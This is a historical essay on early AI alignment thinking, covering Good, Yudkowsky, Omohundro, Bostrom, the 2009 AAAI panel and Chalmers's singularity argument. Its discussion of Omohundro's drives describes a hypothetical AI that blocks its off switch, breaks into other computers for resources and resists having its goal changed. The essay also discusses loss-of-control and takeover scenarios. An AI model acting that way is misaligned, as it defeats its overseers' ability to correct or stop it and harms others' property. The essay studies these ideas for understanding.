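# AI alignment research before 2014: why it was marginal and often dismissed as science fiction

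## The people who worried about AI around 2008, and the state of AI research

AI alignment is the problem of making an artificial intelligence (AI) system pursue what its makers or users intend. The name became common only after 2014. Before that, the few people who worked on the problem mostly spoke of "Friendly AI", meaning advanced AI designed to be reliably good for humans. The American writer Eliezer Yudkowsky introduced that label around 2001, in *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*. The worry was about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI able to do most intellectual tasks about as well as a person, and whatever might come after it, and had little to do with the programs of the day. Yudkowsky and a handful of others thought that such a system could escape human control and do catastrophic harm. That danger, now called AI risk, is an existential risk, meaning one that threatens human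 extinction or the permanent ruin of humanity's prospects.

Most AI researchers of the period either ignored worries about AI or disagreed with them. They are usually said to have dismissed the whole subject as science fiction. That may be true, but it is a claim about what thousands of people thought, so it needs evidence. It also needs to be clear about which argument they dismissed, because the one made in 2008 differed from the one in films.

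### The argument as its proponents made it

The oldest part comes from I. J. Good, a British statistician and colleague of Alan Turing. Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, began hopefully, with the view that human survival depended on building an ultraintelligent machine early. Such a machine could far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person. Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design a better machine, which could design a better one again, and human intelligence would soon be far behind. Good called this an "intelligence explosion" and thought it "more probable than not" that someone would build the first ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century. He wrote that it would be the last invention people ever needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep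 it under control. Some later quotations leave out this condition, but Burden, Clarke and Whittlestone (2023), in *From Turing’s Speculations to an Academic Discipline*, include it.

Good gave no reason to expect that it would be anything else. Steve Omohundro, an American computer scientist, tried to supply one. In *The Basic AI Drives* (2007), he argued that sufficiently advanced AI of any design would show certain "drives", meaning tendencies that appear "unless explicitly counteracted". In March 2008 he had ten minutes to explain this at the first conference on AGI, in Memphis. The previous speaker had discussed military robots and joked that some listeners might prefer chess machines. Omohundro answered that even a chess robot could do harm (transcript published as *AGI-08 Talk*, 2009).

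In Omohundro's example, a robot can predict the consequences of its actions and always picks the action that leads to the most chess wins. If its owner reaches for the off switch and the robot does nothing, it wins no more games. If it blocks the switch, it has, say, one chance in ten of staying on and winning another thousand games, or a hundred wins on average, so it blocks the switch. It needs no survival instinct or grudge against its owner to do this. By the same reasoning, it would break into other computers, because more computing power means better chess and its calculation ignores the losses to their owners. It would also try to stop anyone from turning it into a checkers robot. Omohundro (2016) reported in *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* that his nine-year-old nephew had no trouble with the logic.

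The logic is easy, but it is less clear that a powerful AI would make calculations of that kind at all. Omohundro drew on economics to argue that it would. Economists represent preferences with a utility function, which assigns a number to each outcome. A well-known theorem says that an agent must act as if it maximises the expected value of some such function or else leave itself open to pointless losses. For example, someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis will drive in circles, burning fuel without ending up better off. Omohundro expected that a system able to rewrite its own program would find and remove such flaws, and so come to maximise expected utility.

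That argument is serious, but it has a gap. Burden and colleagues point out that humans are the most generally intelligent species known, yet do not obviously maximise anything. General intelligence therefore does not require maximising, though machines might still turn out differently. Burden and colleagues also describe later work showing why it is hard to solve the problem in practice by rewarding the robot for letting people switch it off. The robot resists if the reward is too low, and has reason to provoke its owners into pressing the switch if it is too high.

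Yudkowsky wrote a chapter for *Global Catastrophic Risks*, which Oxford University Press published in 2008. Much of his draft (Yudkowsky, 2006) is about how people misjudge machines. He argued that people predict other minds by imagining themselves in their place, which works well among humans because they share a brain design, but works badly for anything else. He most feared that a team would build an AI that they sincerely but mistakenly believed was friendly.

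In 2001 the scientist Bill Hibbard proposed that machines learn to recognise human happiness from faces, voices and body language, and that their designers then hard-wire the result as the machines' basic values. Yudkowsky objected that a superintelligent machine with that goal might fill the galaxy with microscopic smiley faces. His *Magical Categories* quotes Hibbard's indignant reply that such a clever machine would read expressions better than any human and "will certainly not be fooled" by tiny pictures. The two men were partly arguing about different questions. Hibbard was defending the machine's ability to tell a face from a picture, while Yudkowsky doubted that the trained goal would draw the line where Hibbard would, since nothing in the training had required the distinction. He thought a machine could understand perfectly well what its programmers had meant and still have no reason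 to do it.

Yudkowsky also thought the change could come fast, by analogy with a nuclear reactor, where each splitting atom causes on average *k* others to split. If each improvement an AI made to itself led on average to 0.9994 further improvements, one improvement would set off a chain of about 1,700 and then stop. At 1.0006 the chain would, on average, keep growing. People could then infer very little from the slow history of AI research about how fast an AI would improve once *k* passed 1, and the work on Friendly AI would have to be done first. The analogy shows that a sudden jump is possible but not that one is likely, because nobody could measure *k* for a machine that did not exist. In *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues (2010) granted that diminishing returns work against such a jump and that the rate of improvement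 "is hard to estimate".

That 2010 paper is useful for another reason. In it Yudkowsky and colleagues themselves used the words "the stuff of science fiction", and they used them of the robot rebellion, in which machines come to resent their low status. The danger they described was indifference: people need scarce resources to live, and an AI may have other uses for them. They made no forecast, either. They had little confidence that human-level AI would arrive within a few decades, could not rule it out, and thought the stakes justified some preparation. A critic who replied that computers do not hold grudges, or that AGI was nowhere in sight, had not yet touched this version of the claim. (Yudkowsky had been less guarded ten years earlier. Burden and colleagues quote his "default scenario", in which the first self-modifying AI to surpass humans has the potential for nearly absolute physical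 power.)

### Who held it, and the company it kept

Two organisations existed partly to work on the subject. Yudkowsky founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, a Californian non-profit that later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), in 2000. The Swedish philosopher Nick Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford in 2005 to study several kinds of large threats to humanity. Much of the thinking happened elsewhere, on mailing lists and blogs. The longest exchange about the intelligence explosion in these years was a blog debate between Yudkowsky and Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University who also held a post at Bostrom's institute. MIRI later published the debate as a book, *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013).

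Nearly all of these people came out of transhumanism, a movement that hopes to use technology to extend the human body and mind beyond their present limits. In the 1990s its members met mainly on the email list of the Extropy Institute, where Hanson was a regular, according to *A History of Transhumanist Thought* (Bostrom, 2005). They discussed cryonics (freezing the dead in the hope of reviving them), molecular machines, and copying minds into computers. Members knew the movement had a reputation problem, and Bostrom and the philosopher David Pearce founded the World Transhumanist Association in 1998 partly to escape the "cultishness" that critics saw in earlier gatherings. Some well-known AI scientists were also close to the movement. Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher who co-edited the proceedings of the Memphis conference, wrote in *The Extropian Creed* that one remark by the roboticist Hans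 Moravec made the movement seem "a dangerous and weird fringe philosophy", and then named Marvin Minsky, a founder of AI, among those behind it.

In *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Bostrom (2003) defined a superintelligence as an intellect that vastly outperforms the best human brains in practically every field. He gave the now-famous example of a superintelligence whose only goal is to make paperclips, and which turns first the Earth and then parts of space into paperclip factories. The same short paper said that a superintelligence would probably find ways to end ageing, upload minds and revive cryonics patients. These predictions may have put off computer scientists who would otherwise have taken the paperclip example seriously. Bostrom still concluded that people should build superintelligence "with great care, as soon as possible", because it could protect them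 from other dangers.

Ray Kurzweil, an American inventor and the best-known futurist of the time, was optimistic about the "singularity", a loose word for the intelligence explosion or for runaway technological change in general. He dated it to 2045 and expected the twenty-first century to bring 20,000 years' worth of progress. The novelist and mathematician Vernor Vinge had popularised the word in a 1993 essay that mentioned possible human extinction. Burden and colleagues recount that Martin Rees, a leading British astronomer, placed both men at or beyond "the visionary fringe" and compared belief in the singularity to belief in the Rapture. His judgement is more telling because he took threats to civilisation seriously and had written a whole book about them.

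Yudkowsky and his colleagues tried to distance themselves from Kurzweil. In 2010 they wrote that powerful AI depended on new insight into software and would not come from steadily faster chips, and they said they were not prophets. But their institute had "Singularity" in its name, and Kurzweil had co-founded its annual public event, the Singularity Summit, at Stanford in 2006, so outsiders could easily miss the difference.

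### A field that had learned to promise less

AI researchers had heard claims of this kind before, and leaders of their field had publicly promised a great deal that they did not deliver. Muehlhauser (2016) reviewed the early forecasts in context for the Open Philanthropy Project, an American grant-maker. In 1957 Herbert Simon, one of the field's founders, predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. Minsky wrote in 1967 that within a generation the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be "substantially solved". The field's reputation for overoptimism is partly undeserved, however. The most notorious prediction, that a machine would have average human intelligence in three to eight years, comes from a 1970 article in *Life* magazine, and Minsky denied making it. In a 1972 survey of researchers, 42 per cent of the 67 respondents thought adult human-level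 intelligence was more than fifty years away.

In 1966 an American advisory committee found no immediate prospect of useful machine translation, and the government cancelled its translation projects. In 1973 a report by the British mathematician James Lighthill led his government to end support for AI research in all but two universities. Historians use the term "AI winter" for a period in which money and interest collapse after large promises fail. They disagree about whether this was one, and one of them counts the decade from 1975 as a boom. Muehlhauser found no disagreement that by the mid-1970s most researchers knew human-level AI would be very hard and were careful not to say otherwise.

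AI researchers turned to narrower problems. The commercial success of the 1980s was the expert system, a program that applies a specialist's rules to one kind of decision. The computer maker Digital Equipment used one to configure customers' orders and by 1986 was saving an estimated $40 million a year. The industry grew from a few million dollars in 1980 to billions in 1988. Veteran researchers were uneasy. At a panel in 1984, the AI scientist Drew McDermott warned of a coming "AI Winter", the origin of the phrase, and urged his colleagues to prevent it by disciplining themselves and educating the public. They failed, and by the early 1990s the market for expert systems had collapsed and many of the companies had disappeared.

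By 2008, a typical AI researcher worked on one well-defined task, such as recognising speech or finding faces in photographs, and judged a method by its score on a benchmark, a shared set of test examples. Few used neural networks, which are programs, loosely modelled on brain cells, that learn from examples. American funding for these had dwindled to almost nothing after Minsky and Seymour Papert proved in 1969 that simple versions had severe limits, and a revival in the 1980s had faded. That changed in 2012, when faster hardware let researchers train networks with many layers, a method called deep learning, and these networks began to get the best scores on the major benchmarks. The people worried about AI had not predicted this any better than their critics. Good had bet on "vast artificial neural circuitry" in 1965, but Yudkowsky, in the 2008 chapter, likened early faith in neural networks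 to alchemy.

When AI researchers stopped discussing human-level AI, other people went on discussing it. Muehlhauser examined a collection of 65 published forecasts of when it would arrive. Only three dated from 1971 to 1992, while 18 came from a close group of futurists who had gathered since the 1990s on mailing lists such as the extropians'. Contractors working with MIRI had assembled the collection, so it probably over-represents MIRI's circle, but that bias doesn't easily explain why so few forecasts date from the 1970s and 1980s. The founders of AI had once discussed the subject, but researchers who came across it again in 2008 found it mainly among transhumanists.

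### What "marginal" means

A subject can be marginal in several ways, and they need not go together. Four of them leave evidence that someone can check.

Few researchers gave most of their working time to the problem, though more had an opinion on it or had once posted on a mailing list. The Singularity Institute said in 2010 that it was "too small to carry out all the needed research".

One measure of how marginal the work was is how much funders spent on it compared with AI as a whole. Yudkowsky wanted "considerably more funding than presently exists", but not a huge amount. He wrote that if the Gates Foundation offered a hundred million dollars, a thousand scientists would rewrite their grant proposals to fit, and most of the resulting work would be worthless. A small budget shows that few funders backed the work, but not that many had considered it and refused.

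The argument seems to have been largely absent from the places where AI researchers published and read, such as the journal *Artificial Intelligence* and the large annual conferences. Yudkowsky found "virtually no discussion" in the technical literature and, as of January 2006, no major works to cite. Omohundro spoke at a new conference devoted to AGI, and Bostrom's paperclip example appeared in the proceedings of an institute for systems research and cybernetics. Here too, the absence has more than one possible cause, since editors may have rejected papers making the argument or people may not have submitted them.

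**Prestige**, or how much taking the subject seriously hurt a researcher's standing, is the hardest of the four to measure, and it is what "dismissed as science fiction" is really about. Yudkowsky wrote that in AI it was daring enough to discuss human-level machines openly, and that Friendly AI was two levels of daring beyond that. He also called it "entirely off the radar", which describes neglect more than contempt. Omohundro remembered a more hostile reception, with audience members at his early lectures on their feet, red in the face and screaming. Both men were describing how their own ideas were received, so neither was a neutral witness. However, the speakers at the 2007 Singularity Summit included Peter Norvig, director of research at Google and co-author of the standard AI textbook, and Rodney Brooks, a leading roboticist at MIT. Giving a talk is not the same as agreeing with the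 hosts, but two people of their standing evidently thought they could appear there without much harm to their reputations.

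## An official verdict: the panel of leading AI researchers in 2008 and 2009

The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) is the main scientific society for AI researchers and runs one of the field's large annual conferences. In 2008 its president, the Microsoft researcher Eric Horvitz, convened a Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures and put the loss of human control over machines on its agenda. The panel's conclusions are probably the closest the profession came to an official opinion in these years.

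### The panel and its task

According to AAAI's published description, the panel would consider what AI might achieve and when, including the prospect that computers would match or surpass human intelligence. It would also respond to concerns about "loss of human control of computer-based intelligences" and separate the myths from the "potential realities". AAAI cited Good on the intelligence explosion and Vinge on the singularity, along with films and Isaac Asimov's "Laws of Robotics", the fictional rules that keep robots from harming people. It placed the anxieties about AI "in the public and scientific realms", so at this stage it did not treat them as purely popular.

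Control was one of many topics for the panel. Grosz and Stone, who were both members, recalled in *A Century Long Commitment to Assessing Artificial Intelligence and Its Impact* (2018) that Horvitz intended a "largely field-internal reflection on the state of AI" that would also cover economics, ethics and law. Some members also felt pressure from outside. Kurzweil's book *The Singularity Is Near* was already out, a film of the same name was on its way, and these members thought non-experts had come to see the matter as urgent.

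The panel had 25 members, including Horvitz and his co-chair, Bart Selman of Cornell University. Other members included Tom Mitchell, who wrote a standard textbook on machine learning; Sebastian Thrun, whose team had built the car that won a 2005 desert race for driverless cars; and Andrew Ng of Stanford. Nobody came from the Singularity Institute or the Future of Humanity Institute, and Omohundro was not a member. In *More on the AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures*, Wallach and Allen (2009), who worked on how to build machines that make moral decisions, a field called machine ethics, found it interesting that no one from that community had taken part.

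The panel did not include the people who were already campaigning about AI risk, so its conclusions are better evidence of mainstream opinion. But this also made it a weaker test of the argument itself, because none of the argument's best-known advocates were there to answer objections.

Horvitz and Selman divided the members into three subgroups. David McAllester, who ran the Toyota Technological Institute at Chicago, chaired the subgroup on the pace of progress, concerns and control. Milind Tambe's subgroup covered the nature and timing of disruptive advances, and David Waltz's covered ethical and legal questions. The members talked by email and phone for several months, then met on 21 and 22 February 2009 at Asilomar, a conference centre on the Californian coast.

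Scientists know Asilomar for a 1975 meeting where molecular biologists discussed the risks of recombinant DNA, the technique of joining genetic material from different organisms. The biologists had paused some of their experiments until they could agree on how to proceed. Horvitz and Selman (2009) wrote in their interim report that August, *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures*, that they had picked the site mainly because it was "simply a fabulous place for a reflective meeting". They admitted that they had also wanted to evoke the 1975 meeting. They hoped to produce a report as crisp and readable as the biologists' and shared the aim of social responsibility, but they wrote that "the symbolism stops there". The biologists had faced an urgent problem, whereas AI had made "relatively graceful, ongoing progress" that its scientists found somewhat disappointing.

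Selman pointed to another difference in a later set of slides, *Intelligence Explosion*. The DNA experiments posed an immediate risk to the researchers and the public, and the biologists could reduce it by physically containing the experiments. Nobody in 2009 had an AI system that posed a comparable danger, and it would have been hard to say what containing one meant.

### What the chairs wrote

The interim report is a few pages long, and its passage on the first subgroup opens with concerns "expressed by lay people" and popularised by science fiction. Horvitz and Selman observed that the public, science-fiction writers and futurists tend to dwell on radical outcomes and overlook the more ordinary opportunities and problems of AI. They cited Kurzweil as an example of someone who expects utopia, and novels and films about robots that escape control as examples of catastrophe.

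That is a narrower account of who was worried than AAAI gave when it set up the panel. The report does not name Good or Vinge. Horvitz and Selman mentioned that the panel had reviewed "prior writings and thinking" about an intelligence explosion, but they did not identify any of these writings or describe an argument from them. Someone who knew the subject only from this report would not have learned that a colleague of Turing's had proposed the idea, or come across anything like Omohundro's chess robot, which resists being switched off without being hostile to anyone. On this point the familiar complaint is fair, because the chairs did present the worry mainly as something out of popular fiction.

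The chairs' conclusion was more careful. They reported "overall skepticism" about an intelligence explosion, a "coming singularity" and "the large-scale loss of control of intelligent systems". These are separate claims, and a person could consistently reject the first two and accept the third. The chess robot needs only a goal, some understanding of consequences and enough ability to act on it. It does not have to redesign itself. The subgroup may have discussed the three claims one by one, but the chairs gave a single verdict on all of them.

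The panel also gave no reasons for its verdict. The closest it came was the remark about disappointing progress, which supports the view that powerful AI was a long way off but does little to show whether people could control such a system once they had built it. The argument that Yudkowsky and his colleagues made in a paper the following year did not depend on powerful AI arriving soon.

After reporting the panel's skepticism, Horvitz and Selman added that members thought more research would be valuable on "understanding and verifying the range of behaviors of complex computational systems". Verifying a program means showing, ideally by mathematical proof, that it will stay within certain limits whatever input it receives. This was a request for work on keeping AI systems under control, though its purpose was more modest, to "minimize unexpected outcomes". The members had also looked at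 existing efforts to write rules of conduct for autonomous machines, some of which the chairs compared to a formal version of Asimov's laws.

Some panelists went further and wanted researchers to define "intelligence explosion" better, distinguish different kinds, and work out how likely and how dangerous each would be. This request matched the concerns of the Singularity Institute. Yudkowsky's comparison with a nuclear reactor had left open how anyone would measure whether an AI's improvements to itself would die out or multiply, and this kind of technical work might have helped answer that. The chairs' wording suggests that it had less support than verification, because they attributed the call for verification to a "shared sense" and the call for research on intelligence explosions only to "some panelists".

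The subgroup also proposed outreach to tell people and organisations about "the low likelihood of the radical outcomes" and explain why scientists were comfortable. It wanted to teach the public about the benefits of AI and turn attention to "actionable, shorter-term challenges". Reassuring the public is compatible with proposing research into how likely the radical outcomes are, which the subgroup did in the same few paragraphs. But the combination is a little odd here, because the panel published no measurements to support the reassurance.

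The chairs also did not put a number on "low likelihood". One member might have accepted the phrase to mean one chance in ten, and another to mean one in a million. The difference was crucial to the people worried about AI, because their argument depended on the size of the stakes. If the danger is human extinction, a one in ten chance would justify a large research programme, while one in a million might justify very little. The panel's verdict is therefore compatible with quite different views about what to do.

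The other two subgroups dealt with matters closer to existing technology. One recommended work on protecting privacy, handing control back and forth between people and machines, and making systems that can explain their reasoning, goals and uncertainties. The other considered who should be liable when an autonomous system causes unexpected harm, how the law should treat systems that advise on medical treatment or weapons targeting, and how people might respond to machines that display feelings they do not have.

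In discussing crime, panel members imagined malicious software that could learn about a person or an organisation over a long period and then act against them in secret. As far as the chairs knew, nobody had yet made such software, but the panel still favoured research on defences "in advance of evidence of such criminal efforts". These researchers were therefore willing to recommend preparing for a harm that had never occurred, provided they could see how existing technology might lead to it. They could picture a cleverer computer virus because viruses already existed, but they had no comparable starting point for picturing a machine that outwits its designers.

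### What the members thought

Two people signed the interim report. It records no vote and includes no minority statement, and phrases such as "overall" and "shared sense" do not show how many members agreed. Such a document is good evidence of what the leaders of a profession are willing to publish under its name, but much weaker evidence of what each member believes, because a group that has to agree on a text will usually settle on wording that nobody strongly objects to. Some of the members' own opinions are known, and they vary more than the report suggests.

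The clearest dissent came from McAllester, who had chaired the subgroup on control. He was a fellow of AAAI with more than a hundred publications, and his work had influenced the algorithms of Deep Blue, the computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997. In July 2009, before the interim report came out, he discussed the singularity with Lance Fortnow, a theoretical computer scientist, who described the conversation in a blog post, *The Singularity* (Fortnow, 2009). McAllester expected two milestones: "operational sentience", when people could converse easily with computers, and then the "AI chain reaction", another name for Good's intelligence explosion. He would not commit to a date, but he said that it could happen in the next couple of decades and would definitely happen eventually.

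Someone who had read the interim report later emailed McAllester to ask whether the group had made any progress in explaining why scientists were so comfortable. McAllester replied that many people had supported the wording. He himself thought nobody should rule out such a chain reaction within a few decades, and he added, "I am trying my very hardest to make it happen."

He also worried about the consequences. The blog post *AI Researchers On AI Risk* quotes a *Pittsburgh Tribune-Review* article in which he called machines that design better versions of themselves inevitable and an "incredibly dangerous scenario". He worked hard to build them despite the danger, and Good and Bostrom had taken much the same position.

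McAllester's email partly supports the report, because if many members backed the wording, the chairs probably did not invent the skepticism, and he may have been in a small minority. But he had led the discussion of this question, and readers of the published summary could not tell that he disagreed with it.

Horvitz's own view was also less settled than his report's conclusions. On 11 January 2011, the American network National Public Radio (NPR) broadcast a story about the singularity on its news programme *All Things Considered*, including interviews with Yudkowsky and others from his institute. arundelo (2011), in *NPR show All Things Considered on the Singularity and SIAI*, pointed out the story to readers of LessWrong, a community blog Yudkowsky had started. The reporter had seen one of Horvitz's projects, a virtual receptionist. Horvitz doubted that such a program could ever lead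 to something that takes over the world, which he likened to expecting a kite to evolve into a 747 on its own. When the reporter asked whether he therefore found the singularity ridiculous, he said no. There had been "a mix of views", he said, and "I have mixed feelings myself".

The kite comparison explains the skepticism better than anything in the interim report. Horvitz was judging from the programs he built, which were nowhere near dangerous. But people did get from kites to the 747 through a great deal of engineering, and Good's argument was about what would happen once machines could do the engineering. Horvitz's "mixed feelings" suggest that he recognized the strength of this argument.

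Grosz presented the panel's findings to an AI conference in 2015, in *One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence*. Her slides listed "differences of opinion within AI community" about disruption, loss of control and "dystopian/utopian futures". This description is more open than the one the chairs had published, and it fits what McAllester and Horvitz said. Her account calls for some caution, though, because she was not among the nineteen people in the Asilomar photograph and was speaking six years later, when the subject had become more respectable. She also gave deep learning as an example of a technical surprise that might lead to a jump in capabilities, but the interim report does not mention deep learning.

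According to Selman's slides, the general sentiment was that AI needed careful study but no urgent action. The warnings had come from outside the field, and members found them too alarmist and perhaps "over-hyped", though he thought that many AI researchers had changed their minds five years later. His account shows more clearly than the report that members were reacting partly to who had issued the warnings. It is unclear from his account how closely they had examined the arguments. They corresponded for several months and met for two days, but they also had privacy, crime, liability and much else to discuss, and they published no analysis of the arguments made by Good or anyone else.

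### The newspaper story and the missing final report

The public heard about the panel before the interim report appeared. On 15 July 2009, members gave a one-hour briefing at a large AI conference in Pasadena. The programme, IJCAI's *AAAI Study on Long-Term AI Futures* (2009), lists Horvitz and Selman as moderators and six other members as speakers, including Tambe and Waltz, who had chaired two of the subgroups. McAllester, who had led the discussion of control, is not listed, though his absence may have had an ordinary explanation.

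Eleven days later *The New York Times* ran a front-page story about the panel by John Markoff, which AAAI lists under "Coverage" on the panel's web page. The headline was "Scientists Worry Machines May Outsmart Man". But in the interim report, which came out the following month, the scientists expressed "overall comfort" and proposed telling the public that there was little to worry about.

Fortnow thought that the article "read a bit like a bad science fiction story". He was objecting to the newspaper's treatment, and he described the panelists, several of whom he knew, as reasonable people. He did reject the singularity, because he believed that no machine is capable of human self-awareness and reasoning. "We are more than Turing machines", he wrote. One of his readers compared him to the nineteenth-century chemists who believed that nobody could make organic compounds in a laboratory.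 Fortnow was not on the panel, but his post shows that a phrase like "overall skepticism" can cover very different views. A person who thinks human-level AI is impossible and a person who thinks it is a century away would both count as sceptics about an intelligence explosion.

Horvitz and Selman called their report "interim" and wrote that the final one had "not yet been issued". Horvitz and Selman's *Interim Report from the Panel Chairs* (2012), a reprint in the scholarly collection *Singularity Hypotheses*, still included that sentence. In 2018, Grosz and Stone directed readers looking for the findings to AAAI's web page for the panel. As of 2026, that page has the chairs' report and the slides from Pasadena, but no other report. The final report, which was the best chance of learning why the members were skeptical, seems never to have appeared.

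The 2012 collection printed two replies alongside the report. Itamar Arel, a machine-learning researcher, thought the report reflected the field's disappointment at the lack of a breakthrough. He thought one might come in the not so distant future, perhaps with help from neuroscience, and named "deep machine learning" as a promising line of work. He wanted researchers to assume for the sake of argument that human-level AI was possible and to ask how long people would be able to control it. He warned that simply dismissing such scenarios might prove "a historical mistake of epic proportions". Vinge's reply was milder. He agreed with the panel that improving collaboration between people and machines was important, and he wrote that "no one need cry in the wilderness" for help, because more and more people would join the effort over time, mostly for happy reasons.

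The panel did have one lasting result. Horvitz thought its questions were too large for a single meeting, and in 2014 he persuaded Stanford University to host a study of AI that would issue a report about every five years for a century. Horvitz (2014), in *Reflections and Framing*, set out eighteen topics for the study, including "Loss of control of AI systems". He still expected delays in putting useful AI to work to outweigh the concerns some people had voiced, and he wrote that anxieties should be addressed "even if they are unwarranted". But this time he acknowledged that scientists as well as science-fiction writers had raised the possibility of losing control of AI. He also asked whether such outcomes were possible and how they might come about, questions the panel could have answered five years earlier.

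## The arguments academics published for and against taking the idea seriously

The AAAI panel reported that it was sceptical but did not publish its reasons. Other sceptics published theirs, though seldom in the journals where AI researchers usually published. The two largest exchanges took place in an engineers' magazine in 2008 and in a journal of consciousness studies between 2010 and 2012. Most of the critics attacked the claim that a singularity was coming. Far fewer addressed the separate question of whether a powerful AI would be dangerous.

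### The rapture of the geeks

In June 2008 *IEEE Spectrum*, the magazine of an international society of electrical engineers, published a special report called *The Singularity*. Glenn Zorpette, one of its editors, opened the issue with *Waiting for the Rapture*, which repeated an existing nickname for the singularity, "the rapture of the geeks". The nickname refers to the belief of some Christians that God will lift the faithful to heaven.

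Zorpette argued that people have always wanted to escape death, and that believers in the singularity expected to do it by copying their minds into computers within their own lifetimes. A conscious computer 400 years from now would be no use to someone obsessed with dying, so their short forecasts looked like wishful thinking. In the same issue, the science writer John Horgan called the singularity a religious vision rather than a scientific one. Michael Shermer, the publisher of *Skeptic* magazine, later predicted in *In the Year 9595* that the singularity was ten years away "and always will be".

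This is a good reason to distrust Kurzweil's dates but a weak reason to reject anything else, because a person can want something to be true and still be right about it. Zorpette partly acknowledged this when he mentioned versions of the idea "that dispense with the life-everlasting stuff", but he did not examine them. The comparison with religion also fits AI risk badly. Someone who hopes to live forever has a motive to predict a friendly machine, whereas Yudkowsky feared that a machine would kill everyone unless its makers solved a very hard problem first. A critic could adapt the charge, since religions also predict apocalypses, but would still have to explain what was wrong with the chess robot argument.

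Horgan also reported that the neuroscientist Wolf Singer had called an imminent singularity science fiction. Singer was talking about how little anyone understood about how the brain encodes information. The journalist Erik Sofge later described the singularity as a faith infused with science fiction. The futurist George Dvorsky objected in *Is It Time to Give Up on the Singularity?*, his piece with Naam, that speculative fiction has some predictive power and that technology could escape human control.

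The magazine also put the question to ten well-known people, most of them from the technology industry. Only three expected a singularity within 70 years, according to a blog post that summarised the issue that May. The psychologist Steven Pinker saw "not the slightest reason" to believe in one. He argued that being able to picture a future is not evidence for it, and cited the domed cities and jet packs imagined in his childhood. Gordon Moore, a co-founder of Intel, was also sceptical. He admitted, "I don't know why I feel that way", then suggested that machines would struggle to match human hands. Pinker's argument works against anyone who offers a vivid scenario as proof, but it has less force against an argument with premises, such as Good's, because a critic can check each premise.

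The most developed attack in the issue was on extrapolation. In *Singular Simplicity* (2008), Alfred Nordmann, a philosopher and historian of science at Darmstadt, denied that technological progress was speeding up. His grandmother, who lived from the 1880s to the 1960s, saw the arrival of electric light, telephones, cars, aeroplanes and antibiotics, and an 80 per cent fall in child mortality in industrial countries. Nordmann, born in 1956, had mainly seen the arrival of the computer. He also argued that even a real trend would not justify the forecasts. Moore's law, the regular doubling of computing power, had held partly because chip makers adopted it as a target and spent vast sums on meeting it, which nobody was doing for medicine or brain science.

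Nordmann's best example was communication between brains and computers. In 2002 people could send a computer 2 bits a minute by thought, and in 2006 they could send 40, or about five letters. Enthusiasts predicted that the method would match the speed of speech by 2020. If the rate had kept growing twentyfold every four years, it would have passed speech by 2014, but that did not happen. As Nordmann pointed out, the great concentration needed to send each bit limited the speed, and a curve drawn through the early figures could not show that limit.

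Nordmann was right about this, and some of his opponents agreed with him. Vinge wrote in the same issue that using trends for outright forecasts was asking for embarrassment. Good's argument does not depend on a trend, because it concerns what a machine could do once it existed, whenever that was. But both critics and defenders underrated hardware. The philosopher David Chalmers, who defended the idea two years later, thought software was the bottleneck and hardware trends were a poor guide, but faster chips were a large part of why deep learning later worked.

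### Chalmers's argument and his critics

Chalmers, best known for his work on consciousness, spoke at the 2009 Singularity Summit and then wrote a 59-page article, *The Singularity* (2010). He thought it a shame that academics had avoided the subject, perhaps because of its "highly speculative flavour". He set out the argument in premises so that anyone who rejected the conclusion would have to say which premise was false.

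He used "AI" for a machine at least as intelligent as an average human, "AI+" for one more intelligent than any human, and "AI++" for one as far beyond the cleverest human as that human is beyond a mouse. His argument runs:

1. There will be AI before long (within centuries).
2. If there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after (within decades).
3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after.
4. Therefore, there will be AI++.

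Each line of the argument carries the condition "absent defeaters". Chalmers used "defeater" to mean anything that stops intelligent systems from using an ability they already have, such as a nuclear war or a decision to ban the research. The condition does not make the argument trivially true, because the argument still fails if people never had the ability to build the next machine.

The journal printed 26 commentaries, some invited by the guest editor and others submitted (Awret, *Introduction*, 2012). Chalmers answered them in *The Singularity: A Reply* (2012), where he counted about fifteen authors who endorsed a singularity or were sympathetic, three mild sceptics and about seven wholehearted ones. Eight of the authors were AI researchers, of whom only Igor Aleksander and Drew McDermott, who had warned in 1984 of an AI winter, were wholehearted sceptics. People who agree to write about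 a singularity are hardly a fair sample of academics, so the count is weak evidence of opinion in general. The commentaries are more useful as a record of what sceptics said when asked to be specific, though by Chalmers's count only three of the seven wholehearted sceptics engaged with his premises in detail.

**The first premise** rested on two arguments. One was that the brain is a machine that people will eventually be able to simulate closely enough to reproduce its behaviour, and that the result would be AI. The other was that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so engineers, who have foresight, should produce it faster.

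The neuroscientist Susan Greenfield denied that the brain works by computation. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus had also denied this, and he later refused to fill in a questionnaire about superintelligence. The cultural theorist Arkady Plotnitsky thought the brain might be too complex to simulate. Selmer Bringsjord, a philosopher, argued that human minds belong to a more powerful class than any ordinary computer. Chalmers answered that his argument does not require an ordinary computer, because if the brain uses some special physical process, engineers might use it too. He replied to Plotnitsky by allowing one century for simulating cells, another for the rest of the brain's structure and a third for the body and its surroundings, and conceded that such estimates "are not science".

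The most damaging objection to the evolutionary argument came from Bostrom and Carl Shulman of the Singularity Institute, who both took the singularity seriously. They argued that even if intelligence evolved on only a handful of planets, anyone able to wonder about it would be living on one of them, so its appearance on Earth is weak evidence of how hard it is to produce. They thought that evidence from other clever animals, such as octopuses, could partly restore the argument. Chalmers accepted enough of this to give evolution a secondary role, so the premise rested mainly on brain emulation.

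Chalmers had allowed centuries for human-level AI to arrive, so most people who called it distant were not denying this premise. Chalmers himself said he would be surprised to see it within three decades. Douglas Hofstadter, a pioneer in the computer modelling of thought, told *IEEE Spectrum* that he doubted a singularity would come in the next couple of centuries. But he thought its effects would be enormous, and he had taken the subject seriously enough to organise symposia on superintelligent machines at Indiana University in 1999 and at Stanford in 2000.

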